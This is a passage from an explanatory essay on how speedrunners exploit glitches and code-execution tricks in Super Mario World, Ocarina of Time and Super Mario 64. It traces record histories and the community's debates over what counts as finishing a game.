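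The switch also had to be in the right slot, so Mario filled the others with spare Yoshis. He then needed a mushroom, which appeared beside the wrong Yoshi, far back in the level, so he sacrificed four Yoshis. Once the switch was in place, the buttons of four controllers supplied eight bytes per frame. The program for the ending needed eleven bytes, so Masterjun made the processor wait for new input between frames. The waiting routine was unstable, and he wrote that he was lucky it worked at all.

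Anta had found a version of this glitch more than a year earlier, but it relied on a bug in an emulator. Masterjun's version worked on a real console, as TASVideos confirms.

In 2014 Masterjun cut the time to 41.98 seconds by going back to nathanisbored's edible Chucks. According to his explanation on TASVideos, Yoshi catches a coin with his tongue at the same moment Mario touches it. The coin disappears, but the game still records Yoshi as holding whatever is in the coin's slot. A Chuck then appears in that slot, and Yoshi swallows it. The game tries to apply the Chuck's power-up, looks up the wrong address for the code, and sends the program counter to 14A13, where there is no memory.

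When the processor reads from an address where no chip responds, it gets whatever byte was last on the wires, a behavior engineers call open bus. It runs that byte as an instruction, which may put a different byte on the wires, and so on. If the right buttons are held beforehand, this chain of accidental instructions leads the processor to the controller data. Masterjun no longer needed the switch, the mushroom or the spare Yoshis, and saved almost 58 seconds.

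The chain is fragile. Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019) trace it byte by byte in *Submission #6432* and call one step "a miracle". Shortly before reaching the controller data, the processor runs the byte F8 over and over. Then, at one address, a controller port supplies two of the eight bits, and the other six are left over from before. This turns F8 into FB, an instruction that helps switch the processor into a mode that imitates an older chip. In that mode, interruptions that would otherwise have ruined the attempt do no harm, and the processor gets through a few hundred meaningless instructions to the player's input.

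Later gains were tiny. *Submission #4797* (BrunoVisnadi, Amaraticando and Masterjun, 2015) saved ten frames with the same method. The 2019 run saved another eight, finishing in 41.68 seconds, by moving Mario more efficiently and shortening the final program from five frames of input to three. The shorter program called the game's own routine for starting the credits. The runners also wrote two-frame programs, but none worked on a real console.

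According to TASVideos' *User Files for Super Mario World*, a player called oddboo posted a run using another method in August 2025 and asked others for help improving it. The run takes 2,549 frames, against the record's 2,505. It makes a shell behave as a Yoshi, which corrupts the number that selects the code for Yoshi's mouth. In February 2026 he used the same idea to run code after 40.13 seconds, earlier than the record run ends. That code let Mario swim through a level without water, but oddboo had not yet used it to reach the ending faster.

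The two big drops came from new ways of reaching the player's bytes. The second used a mistake in the Chucks' data that runners had first exploited to skip part of a castle, which is good evidence that earlier finds mattered here. The same method saved another 18 frames over the next five years.

### Masterjun's total-control run

Once the processor was running controller input as code, that code could do things other than trigger the ending. In January 2014, Masterjun used the set-up from his 1:39.74 run to put his own games inside *Super Mario World*. TASBot played the result on a real console at Awesome Games Done Quick.

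An adapter called a multitap lets several controllers share one port. In *Submission #4156*, Masterjun (2014) used two multitaps to connect eight controllers. Each controller supplies two bytes per reading, and the program read all eight three times per frame, for a total of 48 bytes a frame, or almost 2,900 a second. Masterjun could have managed 30 readings a frame in an emulator, but the device limited him to three.

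IgorOliveira66X (2026) took this much further in *Submission #10588*, a run of two hours and 42 minutes that starts from Masterjun's method and changes the game's music, graphics, text and cutscenes while the game is running. He found more than 500 unused bytes just after a routine that the game runs on every frame, and put his own routine there. He admits that he began without understanding some of the basics of code execution, and learned them as he went with help from ChatGPT.

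### Live players reach the credits

A person cannot press the buttons of eight controllers three times a frame, so live runners needed a different program. In 2014 the player Jeffw356 put together a version a human could perform and completed it on an emulator in 4:59, according to The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes*. This version uses the edible Chuck but sends the program counter to the table of objects' horizontal positions. The player writes the program by leaving koopa shells at exact pixels.

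In January 2015, SethBling, known for his *Minecraft* videos, performed the credits glitch on a Super Nintendo in 5:59.6, as Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) reported. Nobody had done it by hand on a console before. Kotaku Australia's *Near-Impossible Super Mario World Glitch Done For First Time On SNES* added that he had already cut his time to 4:49.8, which also beat Jeffw356's. By the end of February, Carlsagan42 had finished in under two minutes, according to freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015).

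The next large change was to use buttons held down on idle controllers as part of the program. *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (Key, 2018) describes how SethBling connected four controllers through two multitaps, kept certain buttons pressed on them, and finished in under 55 seconds. Kotaku Australia's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute* gives the previous record as 1:13, but a reader there pointed out that another runner had already finished about five seconds faster than SethBling.

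The Brazilian runner FURiOUS held the record in January 2017 with a time of 1:30. Guinness World Records' *Super Mario World 0 exit completed in 41.022 seconds to break record* reports that he finished in 41.022 seconds on 11 June 2020. He considers the hardest part to be placing Yoshi correctly to spit out the red shells. In August 2026, Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario World (0 Exit)* still listed that run as the record, and there is no sign of a faster one since, though Guinness does not necessarily follow the community's leaderboard. FURiOUS's time is not comparable with the tool-assisted 41.68 because TASVideos starts its clock when the console is switched on and live runners start theirs later.

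### What counts as winning

Readers of Hackaday's report argued about whether SethBling had finished the game. One wrote that he "beat the software, but not the game". Another replied that the runners had set the goal of reaching the end credits, and that SethBling had met it without outside help. TASVideos members had the same argument three years earlier, in much more technical detail.

At first, the choice of ending was a matter of taste. A player could change the position of the score digits to get a scene in which the Yoshis say "Thank You", a parade of the game's enemies, or "The End". Nobody could reach the full credits, because the first part belongs to the code for the Bowser fight. "The End" was two or three frames faster than the Yoshis, but DarkKobold preferred the Yoshis. An abrupt "The End", with the level's music still playing, looked to him like an accident, which was why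 others liked it.

They also had to decide how to tell when the game was over. On TASVideos, p4plus2 pointed out that the console has no winning state, only a program with routines for an ending. A member named Derakon asked whether people would accept a run that marked the game as complete in its saved data while Mario was still partway through a level. SmashManiac thought not, and proposed checking the program counter to see whether the processor was running the ending.

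In reply, p4plus2 posted the relevant code. Mode 26 fades out the picture, 27 loads the graphics for "The End", 28 fades them in, and 29 is a single return instruction. The game stays in mode 29 until someone resets it or turns it off, as it does after an ordinary victory over Bowser. A jump straight to 29 would look like a frozen game, so SmashManiac chose the start of mode 27's code as the moment of winning. Another member wanted both the right state in memory and a picture that would convince a viewer, and would have rejected credits that rolled in full and then returned Mario to the level.

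SmashManiac's test is exact, and the credits glitch passes it, but that may not amount to winning. A member called asteron argued that beating a game means conquering it, and that this run avoided everything the player was supposed to do, such as rescuing the baby Yoshis and the princess.

The owner of TASVideos, adelikat, accepted the run in a new category called "ram corruption" (RAM is the console's working memory). He conceded that viewers would not be able to see the difference, so somebody would have to check the memory in future runs. p4plus2 objected that most glitches in the game alter memory in some way, and that there was no sensible way to rank them by size. The site eventually published the run as "glitched" and created a separate class, "corrupts memory", for runs of any game.

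The decision affected what people were willing to work on. bahamete was making the new warp run when anta's file appeared, and he asked DarkKobold whether the two would share a category. He said he would have abandoned the warp run if they had shared one. Other members wanted the fastest run to be called just any% and the longer one to be labelled something like "beats Bowser", as a proposal on TASVideos put it.

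A TASVideos member called Catastrophe suggested the most literal definition, in which victory in *Super Mario World* could mean the fastest time to put the value 26 in the memory cell that stores the game mode. He thought authors of such runs should state their goals this way because corrupted memory makes so many states instantly reachable. His definition would settle every dispute about timing, but it includes nothing a player would recognise as the game. Joel Yliluoma, the site's founder, offered the label "reaches undeserved ending".

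The judges had to choose a different goal for Masterjun's total-control run. It never reaches the real ending, and its first 100 seconds are the same as in his fastest run. The judge, feos, ruled that speed was irrelevant to it. A later run could replace it only by doing something better with the control, and the audience would decide what was better. When Masterjun used code execution to complete the 11-exit route in 8:07.53, TASVideos did not treat that as a record for the route. On the site, feos wrote that once a player has absolute control, the run is "kinda out of serious competition".

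Masterjun then tested how much a player could prepare in advance. He submitted an 11.13-second run that starts from a corrupted saved game. The game protects its saves with a checksum, but the checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a reset during saving can occasionally leave damaged data that passes the check. When the game loads his file, it unpacks too much graphics data and overwrites one of its own routines with his program. Another judge, Nach, rejected the run. He explained on TASVideos that authors may start from an existing save to unlock a mode the designers built in, but not to do the work beforehand and leave it out of the time. Masterjun had argued that the published record also depended on one byte of save memory having the right value at the start, which the site's emulators happened to provide.

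The 96-exit category has run into the same difficulty. Ordinary tool-assisted runs take well over an hour to complete every exit. IgorOliveira66X's *Submission #10095* uses code execution to do it in 18:27. The first judge to take on the submission thought about it for a few days, then left it to someone else.

Oddboo avoided the problem by writing the limits into his goal. The rules for his 8:33.85 run, which TASVideos (2025) published that April, forbid crossing a goal tape, defeating a boss or using a keyhole as the designers intended. They allow any amount of memory corruption, but he may run code only to escape from a crash, never to jump to the credits.

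## Ocarina of Time: from hours to minutes through successive kinds of exploit

*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, which Nintendo released for the Nintendo 64 in 1998, takes 25 to 35 hours in ordinary play (Reid, 2026, *Using Glitches for… Speedrunning?*). The hero, Link, begins as a child. He collects stones from three dungeons to open the Door of Time, takes the Master Sword from behind it, becomes an adult, and wins medallions in a series of temples before he can fight the villain Ganon. Runners needed almost seven hours for all this in 2003. The any% record was 3 minutes 47 seconds in February 2026, according to Reid.

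Players broke Nintendo's 2026 remake within days, Norman (2026) reported in *Speedrunners Didn't Take Long To Find New Ways To Break Ocarina*. Updates soon removed most of their tricks, according to Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026), but nobody can patch a 1998 cartridge.

### The record, and the trick behind each drop

The early times are unreliable. Unlike *Doom*, the game could not record a player's inputs, and Read-Only Memory's *A Brief History of Speedrunning* could find no video older than one from 2006. Ray's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in 'Ocarina of Time'* reports that TSA, a leading runner of that period, also faked some of his times by splicing footage from separate attempts. Later times are better documented, for example in Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion of Zelda*. The "step" column gives the new trick's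 position on the depth scale, or a dash where runners mainly refined an existing route.

| Date | Time | Runner | What was new | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6:45:00 | | Fast play, almost without glitches | 1 | Reid |
| 2005 | 5:04:00 | | A glitch using Link's brief invincibility | 2 | Reid |
| 2006 | under 3:30:00 | Seven Blanks | "Five Bosses" sequence breaks | 3 | Ray |
| Late 2008 | about 1:20:00 | | Reverse Bottle Adventure | 4 | Ray |
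| Early 2012 | 54:02 | Zaccio | Door of Time skip, found in 2008 | 3 | Ray |
| Early 2012 | 46:52 | ZFG | Wrong warp to the credits | 3 | Ray |
| April 2012 | 34:59 | ZFG | Ganondoor wrong warp | 3 | Ray |
| Mid-2014 | 18:10 | Cosmo | Shortcuts and faster text | – | Ray |
| September 2018 | 17:04 | Torje | Get Item Manipulation, found in 2015 | 4 | Ray |
| Mid-2019 | 16:58.366 | Torje | Cleaner play | – | Kotaku Australia |
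| January 2020 | 12:59 | Lozoots | Stale reference manipulation and code execution | 5 | Kotaku Australia |
| February 2020 | 9:56 | Lozoots | A different warp | – | Kotaku Australia |
| Mid-2020 | 7:13 | | GameCube version of the game | – | TASVideos |
| 2022 | 3:55.466 | Murph_E | Later versions of the credits warp | – | Guinness World Records |
| 11 May 2023 | 3:50.950 | Murph_E | Cleaner play | – | Guinness World Records |
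| By February 2026 | 3:47 | | Credits warp | – | Reid |

Speedrunners did not adopt these exploits in order of depth. Memory corruption entered the record route in 2008, and the shallower wrong warps of 2012 then cut the time by more than a third.

Part of the fall in times came from changes unrelated to glitches. Japanese text fits into fewer boxes than English, so runners saved minutes by switching to the Japanese version, and Cosmo saved further time by using the iQue, a Nintendo console sold in China. Recorded times also depend on the timing method. Speed Demos Archive, which uses its own, lists Cosmo's 18:10 run as 15:22.

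### Two medallions and a misplaced bottle

Players knew some strong glitches almost from the start. An item-duplication trick was circulating by 1999, and players could skip the trials in Ganon's castle by letting an explosion throw Link through a wall. Twin Galaxies banned such glitches, so early record runs followed the normal route.

Japanese runners made the first big cut in completion time. The game checks for only two medallions, Shadow and Spirit, before it creates the bridge to Ganon's castle, because the designers assumed that anyone who had those two would have the rest. Players found jumps that got Link into areas meant for later, so they could skip the other temples. Seven Blanks used this route in 2006 to take more than an hour off the record. The route still included five bosses, three in the child's dungeons and two in the temples.

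Reverse Bottle Adventure then let players get the medallions without the temples. Players can assign an item to each of the three C buttons, while the B button is for Link's sword. When Link fills or empties a bottle, the game has to update the bottle's place in the inventory. Ray explains that the game gets the inventory slot number by reading the value stored in memory three places after the button that holds the bottle. An earlier glitch, Bottle Adventure, puts a bottle on B. The value three places after B is the number of the item on the right-hand C button, so the game uses that item's number as a slot number and writes the bottle's contents to the location it points to.

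The item on the C button therefore determines the address, and the contents of Link's bottle determine the value. On 26 April 2007, a player called Acryte worked out that the Broken Goron's Sword gives the address where the medallions are stored. The game stores each medallion as a single bit, so the right bottle contents give Link both medallions he needs. Getting the sword requires a long trading quest, but the new route still took about half as long as the old one.

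Link still had to clear the three child dungeons until 2008, when a player called Mitijitsu used a few sidehops and a jump attack to get through the closed Door of Time. This collision glitch is useful because the game doesn't check afterwards whether Link has placed the three stones on their altar. Once he has pulled out the sword, the game shows the stones there as if he had.

### Ganondoor

On 19 February 2012, the player ChristianF23 posted a way to skip the scene that follows a temple's boss. Link normally steps into a column of blue light, called a blue warp, and the player loses control until Link arrives somewhere else. If Link backflips into the light and uses a bottle and another item at the same time, the player keeps control, and Link tries to play his sword as if it were an ocarina. If he then dies or goes through a door before the warp finishes, the game skips the scene. In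 the Fire Temple, however, this sent him to the entrance of the Forest Temple.

ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp Explained* traces this to a list of 1,556 arrival points. Each way into an area has at least four entries, one for each combination of child or adult Link and day or night. Entries for cutscenes that play on arrival come after those four. To find a cutscene's entry, the game adds 4 to the number of the first entry to skip the ordinary ones, then adds the cutscene's number.

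In the Deku Tree, the first dungeon, the blue warp stores a destination and a cutscene number of 1. If Link opens the door out of the boss's room on exactly the right frame, the door replaces the stored destination with its own, 594, but leaves the cutscene number unchanged. The game then adds 4 and the cutscene number to this destination and sends Link to entry 599, which is inside Ganon's tower as it collapses, just before the last fight.

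The tower doesn't have its own cutscene list, so the game tries to play whatever is at the address left in its cutscene pointer (the stored address of the current cutscene). Depending on what is now at that address, the game may play nothing, repeat an old cutscene or crash. If it doesn't crash, Link faces Ganon as a child without the Master Sword, the only weapon that can kill Ganon. But a cutscene during the fight shows Ganon knocking the sword out of Link's hand, and Link can then pick it up from the ground even if he never had it.

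Scott (2024), in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina*, credits r0bd0g and sockfolder with discovering Ganondoor. They found it while ZFG was still setting records with another wrong warp, from the Fire Temple to the credits. His best time with that warp was 46:52. In April he finished in 34:59 using Ganondoor, and by mid-April runners were finishing in under 25 minutes.

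Runners then worked on the same route for more than seven years. Bloobiebla found a way past Mido, the boy who blocks the path to the Deku Tree until Link has a sword and shield. In the tower, if Link rolled into a falling rock at the right angle, it could throw him backwards through a door. Runners put the odds of this working at about 8 per cent. Skater82297 then found that targeting and untargeting Princess Zelda on certain frames set the angle reliably.

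Cosmo's 18:10 looked unbeatable, according to Ray, but Jodenstone beat it by about three seconds in January 2015 (Game Informer, *New Zelda*, 2015). The next trick, Get Item Manipulation, followed on 5 February (ZeldaSpeedRuns, *Defeat Ganon (Classic Kak) (Beginner)*). When an enemy interrupts Link as he picks up an item, the game stores the item's number and gives him the item later. If he walks up to a closed chest in the meantime, the stored number is replaced by the negative of the number for the chest's contents. A chest in the Deku Tree contains a map, number 65, and the game treats −65 as a bottle, so Link no longer had to leave for another village to earn one.

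Even with that, the record fell by only 72 seconds between mid-2014 and mid-2019. Torje's 16:58 was the first run under 17 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *After four years speedrunners have finally beat Ocarina of Time*. Lozoots beat it by almost four minutes the following January.

### Holding a rock that no longer exists

The new trick was stale reference manipulation. The game keeps the objects around Link in a shared region of memory called the heap, and reuses the space as objects come and go. Each object has a block for its own data, such as its position and angle, and each type of object has a separate block for its code.

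When Link lifts a rock, the game stores a pointer, the address of the rock's block of memory, in Link's own data. While he carries the rock, the game keeps writing the position of his hands and the direction he is facing into that block so that the rock moves with him. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview*, the position is written starting 36 bytes into the block, and the direction is written at 50 and 182 bytes in.

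The programmers anticipated that Link might carry a rock into another area. Reid explains that lifting the rock sets a flag that prevents the game from unloading it. But the game also stops updating objects that are far from the camera, and a rock that stops updating just as Link lifts it never gets the flag. When he crosses into the next area, the game frees the rock's memory but keeps the pointer to it. Link walks on with his arms raised and nothing in his hands, and the game continues to write his position and angle into the old block, even if that memory now holds something else.

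A 2020 tool-assisted run by the French player homerfunky shows the whole process. It takes place in the first village and the clearing in front of the Deku Tree. The target is the code for a "wonder item", an invisible object that rewards Link for jumping across some platforms in time. The table tracks the rock's block of memory, based on the programmer Tharo's notes for the run on TASVideos.

| Moment | What is in the block | Pointer in Link's data | What the game writes into the block |
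|---|---|---|---|
| Link lifts a rock in the village | The rock's data | Address of the block | Link's position and angle, as intended |
| He crosses into the clearing | Free space, open to whatever loads next | The same address | The same numbers |
| He comes back to the village | Part of the wonder item's code | The same address | The same numbers, over instructions |
| He drops the missing rock | The same code, with one instruction altered | Cleared | Nothing more |

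The player spends most of the run making the wonder item's code load in the right place. Link collects rupees, the game's money, partly because a rupee he has taken doesn't load again, which leaves a gap in the heap. He then crosses the boundary between the village and the clearing several times. On some crossings he charges a sword attack, because the attack is also an object that takes up space. On others he looks towards or away from Mido, because the game loads Mido only if the camera faces him.

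Getting the rock also takes two older glitches. Walking While Talking locks the camera on a signpost while Link moves about, and the other glitch delays the camera lock long enough for the rocks to load. As the camera swings back towards the sign, Link lifts a rock just before it unloads, and the player then has to steer him to the clearing while he is off-screen.

Security researchers call this kind of error a use-after-free: a program frees a block of memory, then keeps using an old pointer to it. In *Legend of Zelda*, Cecil, Sauraen and Taylor presented the glitch under that name at the hackers' conference DEF CON. In a typical attack, on a browser for example, the attacker makes the program free a block, puts their own data in the space, and waits for the program to use that data as if it were the old object. In *Ocarina*, by contrast, the game's own code loads into the space, and the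 game damages that code by writing through the old pointer. In both cases, the laborious part is controlling what loads, and in what order, so that the right thing fills the gap.

The glitch's effect depends on what the game loads into the freed memory. ZeldaSpeedRuns distinguishes three levels. The first changes an object's data, for example so that a chest contains a different item. The second changes a pointer to code, so that the game runs one of its own routines at the wrong time, such as one that gives Link nearly every item at once. The third changes the game's code or runs the player's own code. The first two levels are at step 4 of the depth scale, and the third is at step 5.

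### From an angle to the credits

The altered instruction in the wonder item's code is a branch, which makes the processor jump forwards or backwards. Two of its four bytes set the distance, and Link's angle replaces those two bytes. The game divides a full turn into 65,536 angles, and 44 of them send the processor where the runners want, so Link has to face the right way to within about a quarter of a degree, a range Homerfunky calls "pretty big".

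The processor jumps to Link's data, where two neighbouring numbers record the directions in which he last moved and last aimed. The first must be exactly 2052 and the second exactly 30180. In hexadecimal these are 0804 and 75E4, which together form the instruction 080475E4. This instruction makes the processor jump to the address where the console stores its controllers' latest input. If either angle is wrong, the game crashes. None of this code runs until the camera turns towards the wonder item, which gives homerfunky time to set the numbers.

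Two controllers then each supply one instruction per frame. On the first frame, controller 1 holds Z, R, down on the direction pad, and the upper and lower C buttons, with the stick at −16 on both axes. These inputs form 241CF0F0, an instruction to put the number F0F0 into a register that the game never uses. Controller 3's inputs form a jump back to the game, which keeps the processor from running meaningless bytes. The second frame copies the number into half of the cutscene pointer. Two more frames fill the other half, and the last two set the cutscene number. The pointer now leads to a part of the credits set in the village, and the credits begin.

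The run takes 6:37.33 by TASVideos' timing, 13 minutes and 32 seconds less than the site's previous submission. It changes the cutscene pointer and the cutscene number, both of which also matter in Ganondoor, so runners who had studied wrong warps already knew which values to change.

Live runners put their payload in the name they type at the start. They still need the sword, a shield and a Deku Nut, which stuns enemies. In a run described in *Funny Short Speedrun Where Guy Walks by Everything* (2022), the runner Savestate picks up 55 rupees to buy the shield and the nut. He avoids a version that would be five seconds faster, because it works only about 14 per cent of the time.

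Reid explains that the file name takes effect through the game's chain of light sources, in which each entry holds the addresses of the entries before and after it. When a fairy unloads, a routine removes its light by writing each neighbour's address into the other neighbour. Runners use stale reference manipulation to make the fairy's light pointer point to the file name. The routine then treats the two halves of the name as the neighbours' addresses and writes each half to a memory location determined by the other. As a result, the grass in the village acts as an exit and the cutscene number becomes 7, so Link arrives in the credits when he changes areas.

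The runner dannyb told Digital Trends that the name is data arranged to mimic code, and Reid also calls the trick arbitrary code execution. But in the routine Reid prints, the processor never runs the name, and only the game's own instructions write to memory. This would be the strongest form of step 4 on the depth scale, where the player chooses both the value and the address. The tool-assisted run does reach step 5, since the processor runs data entered through the controllers.

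The GameCube version is the original game running inside an emulator that Nintendo wrote. According to Slowking, a TASVideos member, the emulator displayed the final picture of the credits incorrectly, so Nintendo had it play a video of the ending instead. Early runs on this version made the game request the video. By mid-2020, according to another member, evilas, runners had found a way to break out of the emulated console and start the video directly, which brought the time down to 7:13.

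### Twelve years without an explanation

In October 2019, a player known as Glitches0and0stuff noticed that if his boomerang was carrying something when he changed rooms, it could come back carrying a door. Within two weeks he had used the effect to change a chest's contents. After another two weeks players had code execution, and a month after that they had what they call total control, the ability to load programs of any length. MrCheeze worked out the first route to the credits. Reid dates the glitch itself to January 2020, when players began breaking records.

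Players had seen the same thing before. Homerfunky mentions similar cases with bombchus, the game's crawling bombs, including one from 2007. He attributes the long delay in explaining it to a lack of tools, since by 2019 the community could look much further into the game's memory. The boomerang version needs no earlier exploit, only a throw, a turn of the camera and a door. Somebody with the right tools might well have explained it in 2007, so the next twelve years of play contributed less than one might expect. The record route, however, depends on older finds, above all the camera glitch.

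Savestate told Digital Trends that runners wrote programs to show how the game has arranged its memory and simulate other arrangements, and used emulators to follow the code one step at a time. For the 2020 run, Tharo used simulations to look for a set-up that didn't require two out-of-the-way rupees, but found none.

It is harder to say whether the game's decompilation contributed to the discovery. Homerfunky does not mention it in his account, which begins with an odd boomerang throw. The decompilation clearly helps people explain and build on exploits, though. Reid's account of the fairy depends on readable source code for the lighting routine, and the team behind the 2022 demonstration recommends the decompilation to anyone who wants to modify the game.

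A second old puzzle took seven years to solve. In 2017, dannyb posted a video in which he duplicated a room in Dodongo's Cavern, another early dungeon, until floors and walls stopped being solid and the game crashed at one spot on a bridge. Nobody knew why until January 2024, when a glitch hunter called Natalyahasdied explained that the duplicated objects had overflowed into the room's data, the corruption that MrCheeze had described. MrCheeze then worked out which numbers lead to which exits, and dannyb used them to fall through the floor into Ganon's tower, a route runners call Ganonfloor.

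That find mattered because any% is the only category on the main leaderboards that permits code execution. dannyb told Digital Trends that the community bans it in the other categories to preserve what made them distinct. More people compete in "Defeat Ganon, No SRM", which also bans stale reference manipulation and had 1,135 recorded runners in early 2024. Lozoots had lowered its record to 12:57 in May 2023, still using Ganondoor. If the two categories use the same clock, refining the 2012 exploit had by then saved as much time as the new one did in January 2020. Ganonfloor brought the time to 10:52.850 within weeks. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to defeat Ganon in The Legend of Zelda* lists a later record of about 10 minutes 38 seconds.

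### New scenes on an unmodified cartridge

In 2022, at the charity marathon Summer Games Done Quick, a team used code execution to give the game a new ending. Savestate performed the glitches by hand on an original American cartridge. TASBot, the replay device from the *Pokémon* and *Super Mario World* demonstrations, then took over the controllers. The performance lasted 53 minutes and helped to raise more than $228,000 for Doctors Without Borders, according to dwangoAC, in *Triforce% OoT ACE Showcase*. (DwangoAC is Allan Cecil, who also led the *Pokémon Red* project.)

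For years, children had passed on rumours that Link could obtain the Triforce, the golden relic at the centre of the story. In the team's version he obtains it, after first beating the Running Man, a racer who always wins in the real game. At the end he turns into the Link of a much later game, *Breath of the Wild*. Viewers' live Twitch messages appeared in the sky.

The developers had left some of the material unused on the cartridge, including an Arwing, the spaceship from Nintendo's *Star Fox* games. The team rebuilt other parts from pictures Nintendo had shown before release, and invented the rest. None of the data for the Triforce scene is on the cartridge. Its room, music and animation all came in through the controller ports.

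To send that much data, the team needed a faster loader than a player could set up by hand. CCC's announcement of a talk on the project, *How to get the Triforce on an N64 via controller input*, mentions a chain of four loading stages. DwangoAC writes that a player would need twelve arms and have to press buttons on four controllers 480 times a second. The last loader put its data in the Expansion Pak, a memory add-on for the console.

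A cartridge is read-only, so the team changed how the game handled its files. For small changes, the team's code edited the copy of a file that the game had loaded into memory. For larger ones, it changed the game's list of files so that an entry pointed to the team's own data. The game reads music and sound effects from the cartridge as it needs them, so the team changed the code that requests them. The voice actors' lines, for example, replaced the villains' sound effects.

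More than 25 people worked on the project for two and a half years, directed by a programmer called Sauraen. Only Savestate could reliably do the set-up by hand, so the others tested their work on a modified copy of the game that allowed code execution immediately. Cecil later submitted the run to TASVideos with a placeholder instead of the usual input file. The site had no provision for such a submission. The judge, Samsara, promised to find a way to accept it, and was still working on one nearly two years later.

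## Super Mario 64: decades of search that mostly refined known kinds of exploit

*Super Mario 64* (1996) runs on the same console as *Ocarina of Time*, and players have been searching it for glitches for even longer. They have learned to send Mario through walls, past locked doors and far outside the level. But as of December 2026, nobody is known to have made the original cartridge game run a player's own code. Most of its exploits are at steps 2 and 3 of the depth scale, as they were twenty years ago.

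The game takes place in a castle whose paintings lead to other worlds. Mario collects power stars, and many of the castle's doors open only when he has enough. He fights Bowser three times and gets a key to another part of the castle from each of the first two fights. The last fight normally requires 70 of the 120 stars.

### How 70 stars became none

The main tool for avoiding the stars is the backwards long jump. A long jump multiplies Mario's speed by 1.5, according to TASVideos. The programmers capped the resulting forward speed at 48 units per frame but set no limit on backward speed, which the game stores as a negative number. Mario can therefore gain speed exponentially by long-jumping backwards repeatedly. He slows down in the air, so runners do it on a slope, on a rising platform or under a low ceiling, where he lands almost at once. If he started at 16 units per frame and lost no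 speed between jumps, eight jumps would take him to 410.

At around 400 units per frame, Mario can pass through walls. The game updates 30 times a second and splits each frame's movement into four steps. After each step, it checks for walls and pushes Mario away from any within 50 units. If a single step is longer than 100 units, he can cross that zone without ending a step inside it. With enough speed, he can also climb the last staircase, which normally repeats endlessly until he has 70 stars, because he moves past the spot where the game sends him back down.

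TASVideos gives the successive minimums as 70, 31, 16, 1 and 0 stars. The drop from 31 to 16 came from a different trick, the MIPS clip. MIPS is a rabbit that appears in the castle's basement once Mario has 15 stars. Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024), in *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, a catalogue of glitches in four Mario games, describe how the clip works:

1. Mario picks up the rabbit and stands with his back against a locked door.
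2. The game checks his position and finds that he is within bounds.
3. He puts the rabbit down. Mario takes up more room when he is holding it, so the game now shifts him a few pixels backwards to make up for the difference.
4. The game does not check his position again after the shift, which has put him through the door.

The check works, but it applies to a position Mario has already left. The same study describes a similar mistake in a footrace against a turtle, Koopa the Quick. If Mario is in the air when he comes near the turtle, the game sets the race to start once he lands. A player who fires him from one cannon to the next can keep him airborne all the way to the finishing flag, and he wins in zero seconds.

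The door that runners passed with MIPS, the rabbit, normally requires 30 stars. Their route took 16, including one from the level behind the door. They later used backwards long jumps instead of the rabbit to get through, which left only that one star to collect, and then found a way to skip it too. Swordless Link and Mitjitsu released the first tool-assisted run with no stars on 7 December 2007, less than eleven and a half years after the game's release. FunilaSM64 completed a zero-star run by hand in 2011.

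### Parallel universes

After the zero-star method, one famous obstacle remained, a door at the bottom of the moat that serves as a second entrance to the castle basement. Mario can open it once he has drained the water, but by then he has already been in the basement. If he could open it underwater, he would not need the first key and could skip the first Bowser fight. A runner called AKA told Swordless Link in a chat that they could not improve the game any further "apart from opening the door in the moat, which is impossible".

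Other players had modified the game to test the door and found that it worked underwater if Mario ran into it. There was a single frame in which he could be running instead of swimming, but the shape of the castle grounds seemed to prevent him from reaching the door while running. In 2015 Tyler Kehne, who makes tool-assisted runs, identified a glitch that solved the problem.

The game stores each of Mario's coordinates as a 32-bit floating-point number, which can represent very large values and fractions. When it checks for the floor beneath him, however, it drops the fraction and keeps only 16 bits, enough for 65,536 whole numbers, from −32,768 to 32,767. Numbers outside that range wrap around, so the floor check treats two positions exactly 65,536 units apart as the same. The level's floors therefore repeat every 65,536 units in both horizontal directions, and players call the copies parallel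 universes.

If Mario stands at a horizontal coordinate of 1,000.5 and moves at 262,144 units per frame, the game splits that movement into four steps of 65,536 units each.

| Moment | Stored coordinate | Coordinate in the floor check |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000.5 | 1,000 |
| After step 1 | 66,536.5 | 1,000 |
| After step 2 | 132,072.5 | 1,000 |
| After step 3 | 197,608.5 | 1,000 |
| After step 4 | 263,144.5 | 1,000 |

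The game finds the same patch of ground under Mario each time, so it lets him keep running through empty space. At a quarter of that speed, his first step would take him to 17,384.5, which is past the edge of the level but short of the next copy, so there would be no floor under him. The simplest way to travel is therefore to visit only every fourth copy. In two dimensions this leaves one copy in sixteen, which is why TASVideos says the restriction rules out 93.75 per cent of possible routes.

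The copies contain floors and ceilings but no walls, objects or water. Walls are missing because the game checks for them using Mario's full floating-point coordinates. Stars are objects, so Mario has to return to the real level to collect one.

Mario can open the moat door by reaching it from a parallel universe, a copy of the level where the moat has no water. He first builds up enormous speed on a lift in a small level beneath the moat, leaves that level while the game still has his speed stored, and swims ashore. He then runs into a parallel universe and comes back straight into the door. Because the copy of the moat is dry, he arrives running, and the door opens because the game checks whether he has touched a door before it checks whether he is in water.

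Kehne and a colleague, sonicpacker, first demonstrated this with 10 stars, which they needed to enter the small level. To reach it with no stars, the team used another consequence of the missing speed limit. Mario's jump height depends on his horizontal speed, so with several thousand units of backward speed he jumps downwards, passing through the full depth of the water in one frame.

Much of this works in an emulator but crashes a real Nintendo 64. Peter Fedak recorded data from the crashes and traced them to the instruction that converts a floating-point number to an integer. If the result doesn't fit into 32 bits, the console's processor stops with an error, while ordinary PC processors produce a wrong number and carry on. The team made the run for the console, so they had to lock the camera inside the real level and lose a little time to other precautions.

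The 2016 run "1 Key", with a time of 4:21.67, was the largest single improvement in the category since December 2007. Parallel universes, a new mechanism found in the game's nineteenth year, made possible something that experienced players had written off. Players still use Mario's speed and position to reach a part of the game early, though, and the mechanism gives them no deeper access to the machine. The trick also depends on the backwards long jump, an earlier discovery.

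### Frames and seconds

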